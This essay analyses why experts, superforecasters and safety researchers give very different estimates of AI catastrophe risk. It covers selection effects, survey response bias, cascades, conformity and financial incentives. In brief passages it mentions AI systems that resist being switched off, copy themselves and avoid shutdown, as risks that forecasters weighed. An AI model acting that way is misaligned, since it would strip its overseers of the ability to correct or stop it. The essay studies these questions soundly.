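Superforecasters were selected differently, for their scores in forecasting tournaments rather than their views on AI. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives every dramatic change a 10% chance and another gives each one 30%. If 10% of the changes happen, the first forecaster averages 0.09 and the second 0.13, so the first ranks higher. If 30% happen, the averages are 0.25 and 0.21, so the second ranks higher.

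Superforecasters do much more than give every question the same probability, and part of their skill may be noticing when the usual pattern is about to break. But a tournament made up mostly of questions about whether a government will fall this year rewards people who expect that it won't. Such questions give forecasters little practice in judging a technology that could transform the world over several decades.

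There is some direct evidence that superforecasters bring this expectation to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from April and May 2023 in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

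According to the institute, the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the view that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones after arriving, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

The disagreement also extends beyond AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, on the results of the 2022 tournament, reports that the median domain expert put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' odds were about two and a half times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times for extinction. A general presumption against drastic change would produce this widening gap, and so would recruiting experts from fields that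 attract people who worry about drastic change.

### How an argument loses its critics

Selection also affects which arguments people hear. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's account of how. Someone encounters an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true, and hears a first round of arguments. The arguments' apparent strength is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who are unconvinced leave. Those who find the arguments promising raise their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply, and the process repeats.

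The deeper arguments reach only people who already liked the earlier ones, so after a few rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim. Believers can then truthfully say that nearly everyone who has studied the matter agrees with them. Trammell thinks most people picked at random would remain unpersuaded even if they were made to listen to every argument.

The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose a case has five steps, and at each step 80% of the people who hear it accept it and the rest drop out. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, 410 hear the fifth and 328 accept the whole case. More than two-thirds of the original audience have rejected it, yet 80% of those who heard it to the end believe it. Because the sceptics left at five different points, each of their objections looks mistaken to four out of five people who considered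 the same step. Trammell describes this as an extremely secure-feeling position for the believers, but they would feel just as secure if the claim were false.

A related problem arises when one side of a debate has more people with time to develop its case. Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety compared the debate about AI risk with Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. Apologists have answers to all the common objections, and most of their opponents have never heard those answers, so apologists sincerely feel that they win on the merits. There are also far more full-time apologists than full-time critics of apologetics. A fair-minded newcomer who read everything both sides had written would therefore find the Christian case better developed, whether or not God exists.

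Something similar could happen with AI. A machine-learning engineer who hears the case for extinction and puts the chance at one in a million is unlikely to spend years arguing against it within AI safety, and will probably go back to engineering. If asked for reasons, the engineer might give a crude answer, and the safety community might already have a good reply. If people were paid to develop the sceptical case for several years, it might become as sophisticated as the case for extinction. The Samotsvety members thought this was more worrying when the people who leave are more capable, such as neuroscientists who think the relevant abilities are far beyond current methods, or policy specialists who expect society to cope.

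Sceptics' lack of interest is also a practical obstacle to research. A commenter on *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* expected that the hardest part would be finding a sceptic who cared enough to engage seriously.

Noosphere89 also quotes a writer who compares some belief systems to advance-fee scams, in which an absurd opening email puts off everyone except the gullible. Even if everyone in a movement is honest, an implausible early claim may leave it with fewer informed critics of its later claims, because the people best able to refute them have already left.

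Selection among arguments can also make the danger look smaller. Someone who found an easy way to build a lethal AI system would have strong evidence that the danger is high and an equally strong reason not to publish it. The public case for danger may therefore lack some of its best evidence.

### True theories have the same pattern

Evolutionary biology looks much like apologetics from the outside. Nearly everyone who studies it in depth accepts it, its defenders have compiled long lists of replies to creationist objections, and most creationists don't know the replies. The Samotsvety members raised this example themselves and accepted that a one-sided balance of arguments doesn't show that a view is wrong. New theories that later turn out to be right also start with a small group of enthusiasts, while most other scientists would rather work on something else than refute them.

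The selection argument therefore can't lower anyone's estimate of AI risk to a particular figure, but it does make the impression that believers have better arguments weaker evidence. One Samotsvety member who gave the selection argument a lot of weight still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 10%.

Some people think the poor quality of the arguments against AI risk is evidence that the risk is real. In the comments on Noosphere89's post, a reader called Raemon describes being unsure for years whether the case for AI risk was sound or merely clever. Reading the critics helped settle it, because they did not seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agrees that bad rebuttals are evidence for a claim but thinks they are weak evidence here, given how strong the filter is. This seems right to me. If the ablest sceptics tend to leave the subject,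 those who still write about it are a poor guide to how good the sceptical case could be. Raemon adds that some recent critics do engage with most of the real points, so the debate may be less one-sided than it used to be.

Biology and medical students hear the case for evolution whatever they think of it, so we don't have to rely on volunteers to assess it. The theory also makes predictions that fossils and genes can contradict. The closest equivalent for AI risk is the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose sceptics could not simply drop out at the first weak step in the argument. They spent a median of 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, compared with 31 hours for the concerned group, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

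Hardly anyone changed their estimate much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes closed about 8% of the gap between the groups, measured in log-odds. Many participants said the arguments they heard during the project were not what changed their estimates.

This result fits Trammell's prediction that people who hear all the arguments mostly stay unpersuaded. One commenter on the project took it as an extremely strong sign that the arguments for high risk are not good enough, since they failed to move intelligent people with good forecasting records. But the Forecasting Research Institute recruited the participants because they disagreed, so the sceptics were far from a random sample and might have been unusually hard to persuade. They also generally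 distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real AI systems would affect them more, but few such demonstrations existed in spring 2023. The project is good evidence that ignorance of the arguments did not explain these sceptics' low estimates, but much weaker evidence about whether the arguments are sound.

### Do the unconcerned know less?

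If sceptics leave early, they should know less about the subject than believers do. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

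Many experts did not know these ideas. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The respondents who were least concerned about catastrophe tended to know the least. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23).

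A correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement with that statement. Despite the paper's title, the results are ratings of agreement with statements on a five-point scale, not probabilities, so we can't use them to work out how much a better-informed expert's estimate would differ.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. For example, an engineer who assumes that people can always switch a machine off might become more worried after learning why a capable system might resist. If Field is right, teaching AI researchers about safety would raise their estimates, and the low estimates of people who have not studied the subject would deserve less weight.

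The opposite explanation is at least as plausible. People who are already worried seek out the literature and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the idea far-fetched never read far enough to learn about instrumental convergence. Trammell's account predicts this pattern. Social ties could also explain both the concern and the vocabulary, because somebody with friends in AI safety will probably pick up both from them.

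Field measured knowledge and concern at the same time in the same people, and the two would go together under any of these explanations. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing what each person believed before learning the concepts. The choice of concepts makes the problem worse, especially the most obscure of the four, coherent extrapolated volition. This is the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The AI safety community coined the phrase, and a person can think hard about whether AI is dangerous without encountering it, so knowing it may reflect contact with that community more than knowledge of the risk.

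The sample is also a problem, because most of its safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, but they were much more concerned than the others. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also knew the safety vocabulary best, so a few of them could account for much of a correlation this weak.

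In one part of the survey, which could in principle show cause and effect, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a well-known warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts did not differ clearly in their effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that people stop being sceptical once they read the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued the survey after it, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

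The AI Impacts survey has the same ambiguity in a much larger sample, because respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates. But the difference was modest: the median extinction estimate was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought about them little, less than a doubling of the odds. On the broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, both groups had a median of 5%. The gap between safety leaders and other people is many times larger, so having thought about the subject can't be the main thing that sets the leaders apart.

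### Who answers surveys

Surveys add another round of selection because people choose whether to reply. Field estimates a response rate of 10% and warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part. The statements in Field's survey came from earlier interviews with AI researchers by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Gates reports that a very low response rate skewed that sample towards friendly people.

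The AI Impacts surveys had only somewhat higher response rates, at 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates are normal for this type of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and predicted around 10% for invitation lists as long as theirs. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be substantially biased, and leading medical journals generally expect a rate of about 60%.

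Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 people who had responded to their survey and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Correcting for these differences would hardly change the result, and might raise it. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median, and highly cited researchers gave answers similar to everyone else's. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so including more respondents from the first group would raise the overall estimate.

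The comparison can't show whether, among people with the same job, sex and citation count, opinions about AI affected who replied, but there are some clues. In 2023, 492 people, or 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. According to AI Impacts, they could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. A very small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-responders didn't respond because of their opinions, though Katja Grace thinks the true share is lower.

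Every respondent saw the question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, and 58% of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more. If Grace's 10% of non-responders would all have given less than 5%, and the others resembled the people who replied, then 52% of non-responders would have given at least 5%, and the median would not change. But if that share were below about 49%, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. A nine-point gap between people who fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI and people who ignore it would not be surprising.

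The concerned minority is much harder to attribute to who chose to respond. About 1,000 respondents, or 38%, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation put that chance at zero, those 1,000 would still be more than 5% of all the researchers invited.

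## How colleagues and communities shift estimates

Once people with similar estimates work together, they can also change one another's minds. A recruit at a safety organisation may hear colleagues put the risk at 20%, while a new doctoral student hears a supervisor laugh at the idea. Both may move towards the views of the people around them, which psychologists call conformity. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes informational influence, in which people set aside their own belief because they think others know more, from normative influence, in which they do so because opposing the crowd makes them uncomfortable.

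Deferring to people who know more can be sensible. A recruit learns something about the danger if twenty careful colleagues each independently estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe, but much less if nineteen of them took the number from the twentieth. She may have no way to tell which happened.

Conversation can also cause group polarization, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking to each other. Suppose ten people each put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 10%, each for a different reason. After sharing their reasons, they could all move to 20%, and they may be right to. But people who lean towards worry will think of more reasons for worry than for calm, and anyone who wants the group's respect has a motive to sound slightly more worried than average. The same process could move a department of sceptics from 1% to 0.1%.

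### How a sensible group settles on the wrong answer

An information cascade begins when people who decide in turn see what others decided and stop using their own information. In the standard model, the truth is either "dangerous" or "safe", each equally likely at the start. Each person gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and then announces a verdict. Those who decide later hear the earlier verdicts but not the signals.

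1. The first person announces whatever her signal indicates.
2. The second person does the same if his signal agrees with her verdict. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts match, the third person should join them even if her own signal disagrees. Her signal cancels the first verdict, and the second verdict still counts for something. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so nobody's signal matters any more.
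4. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third person starts afresh.

For each pair of people, the probabilities are:

both right = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595

both wrong = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195

The remaining 21% of pairs disagree, and the process restarts. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

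One person deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a group whose members hear each other's verdicts in turn does only slightly better. If 25 people wrote down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. By the sixth person, more than 99% of groups are in a cascade, in which people follow the earlier verdicts regardless of their own signals. An outsider who then hears a thousand people agree has evidence worth odds of about 3 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 from a single person's signal.

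Discussions of AI risk differ from this model because people share numbers and reasons as well as verdicts. Someone who says 3% when everyone else says 20% conveys information that a yes or no would have hidden. But sharing numbers can lead to double counting. Suppose two colleagues start at 5%, and each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe. After sharing that evidence, both should be at 17%. If each then treats the other's 17% as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, both reach 46% without having learned anything new.

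### What happens when people see each other's guesses

A crowd's average can be more accurate than most of its members' guesses because individual errors cancel when guesses are independent and scattered evenly around the truth, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when guesses aren't independent. They asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some participants saw the others' answers or the average, while a control group saw neither. Seeing other answers narrowed the spread and made participants more confident, but it didn't make the group's collective estimate more accurate.

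Later experiments look more favourable. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds and could take each other's answers into account. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose the truth is 20 and three people guess 10, 20 and 60. Their average guess is 30, and the average individual error is about 17. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 25, 30 and 35. The average individual error falls to 10, but the group's average is still 30. The truth now lies outside the range of their answers, so an observer who relies on their agreement will be misled. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start with a bias, where people bunch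 more tightly around the wrong value.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that whether social influence improves a group's estimates depends on the combination of how centralised the influence is and how the initial guesses are distributed. A community that follows a few well-known writers is highly centralised, which could improve or worsen its estimates depending on what its members would have guessed on their own.

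These experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could measure participants' errors. For AI risk we can see only the spread of estimates. Among the safety leaders polled in February 2026, that spread is wider than we would expect if they were under pressure to conform to a particular number. But none of them gave an estimate below 5%, the median among published AI researchers in 2023, so a social norm could still be discouraging low estimates. The entry filter described earlier would also explain why there were none.

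### Pressure towards higher estimates

Nuño Sempere, one of the Samotsvety forecasters, noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, a centre of AI development and AI safety, often raise their estimates of AI risk. Sempere suspects that leaders of the safety movement there treat the arguments for high risk and fast progress as the rational ones, and so reward newcomers for finding them convincing. Leaving their usual surroundings also makes people more receptive to unusual ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. Sempere was alarmed to see this at a rationality camp for young people, though an instructor replied that the camp had since separated from its parent organisation and tried to correct the problem.

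One of Sempere's examples shows how such pressure could change an estimate. Some analysts estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, which tends to give lower figures. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has argued that this method is biased. Sempere felt pressure to treat the matter as settled and drop the method, when the reasonable response was to give some weight to both Soares's objection and the lower figures.

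This is one person's testimony, with no record of how many people moved or what they believed beforehand. Sempere concedes that it is largely a reaction to views that circulated between 2016 and 2019 and that perhaps nobody holds now. The movers' estimates may also be higher because in the Bay Area they meet people who build the most advanced systems, and what they learn may be good evidence of danger. Or they may have moved because they were already growing more worried. Sempere's observation fits all of these explanations about equally well.

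*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey taken before and after a much briefer exposure. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

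Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Before the event, people with more and less knowledge of the subject gave similar estimates, but afterwards the less knowledgeable gave higher ones. We would expect this if hearing one side's case for the first time has a large effect that later reading partly offsets, but ten experts are too few to establish that.

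The audience also became more confident, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. They may be right, but confidence also rose in Lorenz's experiment, where accuracy did not improve, so a rise in confidence can't show that the audience learned something true. The speaker was one of the two authors, the survey had no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

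The average shift was about 0.26 in log-odds. Going from the published researchers' 5% to the safety leaders' 25% requires a shift of 1.85, about seven times as large. One evening with a persuasive speaker does not produce a change that large, but years of daily contact plausibly could.

### Pressure towards lower estimates

The history of AI discourages academic researchers from making bold predictions. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a 2017 meeting of academics, futurists and people from technology companies at Asilomar, California. The futurists talked freely about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. The academics, including Conitzer, disliked such speculation. AI had gone through "winters", periods when the field had a bad name because earlier researchers had promised too much, and academics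 had learned to value rigorous results over predictions.

This caution is a norm about what researchers should discuss, and it does not necessarily lead to low estimates. A professor who refuses to speculate about extinction is not assigning it a low probability, such as 0.1%. But if nobody in a department will discuss the possibility, students may conclude that informed people have considered and dismissed it.

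The norm appears to have weakened. Conitzer writes that academics remain a bit more cautious than others, but that current systems can already do so much that the subject no longer requires much speculation. At an October 2026 meeting run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, people no longer fell into the neat groups of 2017. Conitzer's working group there tried to list the conditions under which letting AI improve itself would make sense. Everyone in the group was sceptical of the idea, but they proposed very different conditions because they had different dangers in mind.

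Some academics still felt the older pressure in 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. The interviewees included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive.

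The two groups also described different working environments. All the company researchers reported regular internal discussions of AI improving itself, and one said that leaders encouraged them. One academic said that raising such themes risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that people in universities fear losing funding over it. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Participants generally said that their colleagues shared their views.

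The interviewees offered explanations for this other than peer influence. Some at the companies described a selection effect, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. One who had left a company credited first-hand evidence of how quickly AI had improved and how often objections had proved wrong. More sceptical participants mentioned the companies' need to impress investors. We can't tell from these interviews how much each explanation matters. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and only one researcher developed the categories for sorting the answers.

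Researchers can also doubt an intelligence explosion without doubting a catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academics and people in industry gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, whereas academics should have given a lower one if academic culture held down their estimates. Most people in industry don't work at a leading AI company, so the comparison doesn't rule out a gap between universities and those companies. But it does suggest that academic caution has affected what researchers say about the speed of progress more than the probability of extinction they give in an anonymous survey.

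### Misjudging what colleagues think

People can conform to a view that their colleagues don't hold. If everyone in a department privately worries about AI but assumes the others would laugh, all of them may keep quiet, and each may take the others' silence as evidence that the assumption was right.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) examined how well experts know their peers' opinions on a related subject. In early 2025 they asked 67 people to estimate the probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience will exist by 2040, and to guess the median estimate within their own expert group.

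| Group | Participants | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts thought their colleagues were much more cautious than they were. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may stop people from saying they expect conscious machines soon, or that the survey may have attracted people with unusually high estimates and the participants failed to allow for this.

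The forecasters made the opposite mistake and guessed too high, which is hard to explain by pressure against high estimates. Every group guessed between 30% and 42%, although the true medians ran from 15% to 50.5%. Perhaps people who don't know what their colleagues think guess about a third. If they then conform to that guess, the AI experts' estimates will fall and the forecasters' will rise, bringing the groups closer together. However, there were only seven forecasters, and on a second question, about public belief in digital minds, no group misjudged its peers by a statistically significant amount.

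There is evidence that the people most worried about AI risk make the reverse error. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the 2022 tournament, reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. Someone whose friends mostly say 20% may well think 20% is an ordinary estimate.

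### Months of argument, little movement

The 2022 tournament suggests that colleagues and communities do not easily shift estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then discussed the forecasts online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Participants could earn money for persuasive arguments, but after four months neither side had materially moved the other, according to Karger and colleagues.

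Forecasters did change their estimates, but not always towards the other group's. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, reports that superforecasters' and experts' estimates of AI risk moved somewhat closer together. The superforecasters as a whole became more sceptical, so the experts must have lowered their estimates by more. McCluskey suspects mild peer pressure, because 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction and only 27 AI experts did. An expert who commented on the account remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, so individual changes may have partly cancelled out.

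McCluskey's most striking example is the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment. During the debates, the experts cut their median forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the sceptics' figure. By the following summer, McCluskey was already citing an estimate of up to $150 million for one company's next model, while the forecasts ran to 2030. Discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate here, but the median may rest on very few answers. Many questions were optional, and only two AI experts answered a similar one on the amount of computing. If equally few answered this one, one person's change of mind could have moved the median by billions.

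The scoring may also have encouraged conformity. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. McCluskey thinks this gave participants an incentive for groupthink. But according to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted other people's, so someone could forecast 20% and still earn a reward for predicting that others would say 1%.

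Forecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This could mean that better judges see less danger, or that the scores partly measured membership of a social group. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

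Mundane reasons help explain why the debate changed so little. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants describe slow comment threads, waits of more than a week for a reply, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore tested persuasion by strangers over the internet, and it is much weaker evidence about the influence of a friend, a supervisor or an admired colleague.

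The 2023 adversarial collaboration allowed closer contact, with video calls over eight weeks, but the two camps still ended at 20% and 0.12%, close to where they had begun. The debate did not cause all of that small movement. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

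The participants still disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for such systems, and how well society would respond. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would catch an AI system with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

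The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. Ezra Karger, who helped run both projects, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups are concerned about AI but strongly disagree about the timing.

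Public debate divides along similar lines. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It compared the premises behind 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements were over cause and effect or what will happen. Another 19% were over current facts, though these made up 39% of the premises, and 11% were over values. Pessimists tended to see AI as something whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee, while optimists tended to see it as something that engineers design and can correct.

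This analysis covers the stated arguments of people whom one host chose to interview, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers hold their views. Still, it makes two simple explanations for their disagreement less likely, since optimists and pessimists seem to have similar information about today's AI and both regard extinction as terrible. They disagree about how systems far more capable than today's would behave, and experience has not yet shown either side to be wrong about that.

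### Independence or entrenched group views?

The participants may have failed to converge because they were thinking for themselves. If so, the experts' high estimates and the superforecasters' low ones each represent many separate judgements and deserve more weight. Some evidence supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that pooling the tournament's shorter-range forecasts made them considerably more accurate, which could not have happened if everyone had made the same errors.

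The experts also didn't simply copy their community's best-known numbers. In a 2020 book widely read among effective altruists, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction from AI, and its nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war.

Nevertheless, resisting strangers' arguments for a few months is poor evidence of independence, because a person who took a view from friends ten years ago can sincerely defend it against outsiders. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence for what they already believed, since nobody could embarrass them over forecasts for 2100. They note that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern could also arise if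 the two sides honestly agree about the next few years and disagree about what follows.

The adversarial collaboration produced more direct evidence of group ties. For both sides, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably informational influence, because people would assume that colleagues they trust had seen something new. Even so, if members of a group wait for each other to update, their estimates are not independent evidence, and a cascade can keep all their estimates unchanged while each person behaves reasonably. Field's 2025 survey also found two clusters of opinion among AI experts, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent.

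Temperament may explain some of the stubbornness. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests a general outlook on disaster that may predate their contact with colleagues. Overall, the evidence fits entrenched views, partly shared within groups, better than it fits independent judgement, and such views can keep estimates low as well as high. In 2023 the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities would sway them. If those demonstrations come and each sceptic waits to see what the other superforecasters do, that will be much stronger evidence of entrenchment than their failure to be persuaded by the other side's arguments.

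## How money, careers and reputation shape stated risk

Forecasters can also have reasons unrelated to accuracy for giving a particular estimate. They may own shares in an AI company, depend on a donor who fears AI, or want press attention. Nobody has measured how strongly such incentives affect estimates of AI catastrophe, but researchers have studied similar incentives in other fields, including some where the outcome soon showed who was right.

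### Chemicals and nuclear waste

Toxicologists often have to judge from animal tests whether a chemical causes cancer in people. In 1992 Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published a survey of American toxicologists, which Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, describe more briefly. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, asked many of the same questions in Canada, and Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, did so in Britain. One question was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. These are the shares who agreed, by employer:

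| Survey | Replies | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 1992 | 170 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain, 1994 | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

In all three countries, toxicologists who worked for industry were the least willing to draw the alarming conclusion. A general distrust of animal tests doesn't explain this, because the American industry toxicologists had slightly more confidence than the others in animal tests as a guide to human health, and became less confident only when a test found cancer. In Canada, between 68% and 72% of each of the three groups called animal tests in general reliable. We would expect people to hold unwelcome results to a stricter standard if their interests affected their judgement.

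The gap between industry and academia was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, so chance could explain the gap there. It could also explain the British gap. Chance is less likely to explain why the industry group came lowest in all three countries.

Slovic and colleagues warn that toxicologists with different employers also differ in many other ways. In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry toxicologists, and women rated almost every hazard as more dangerous than men did. The industry toxicologists were also less worried than the academics about alcohol and suntanning, although chemical companies gain nothing from lower concern about either. Some of the gap between the two groups therefore probably reflects who goes into industry.

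Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, separated differences in perceived nuclear risk between employers from differences between academic fields. They used a survey answered by 1,011 scientists and engineers, all members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico, which both have large federal nuclear facilities. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes the survey in detail. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear power and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. But whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more danger than those who worked for federal organisations, for private laboratories or as business consultants.

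Government employees gave high estimates for chemicals, while federal employees gave low ones for nuclear waste. The employer's role may explain this difference, since many government toxicologists work for regulators, whereas the federal government produces nuclear waste itself. But scientists who consider the waste very dangerous may also avoid working at nuclear laboratories, so the survey can't separate an employer's influence from selection.

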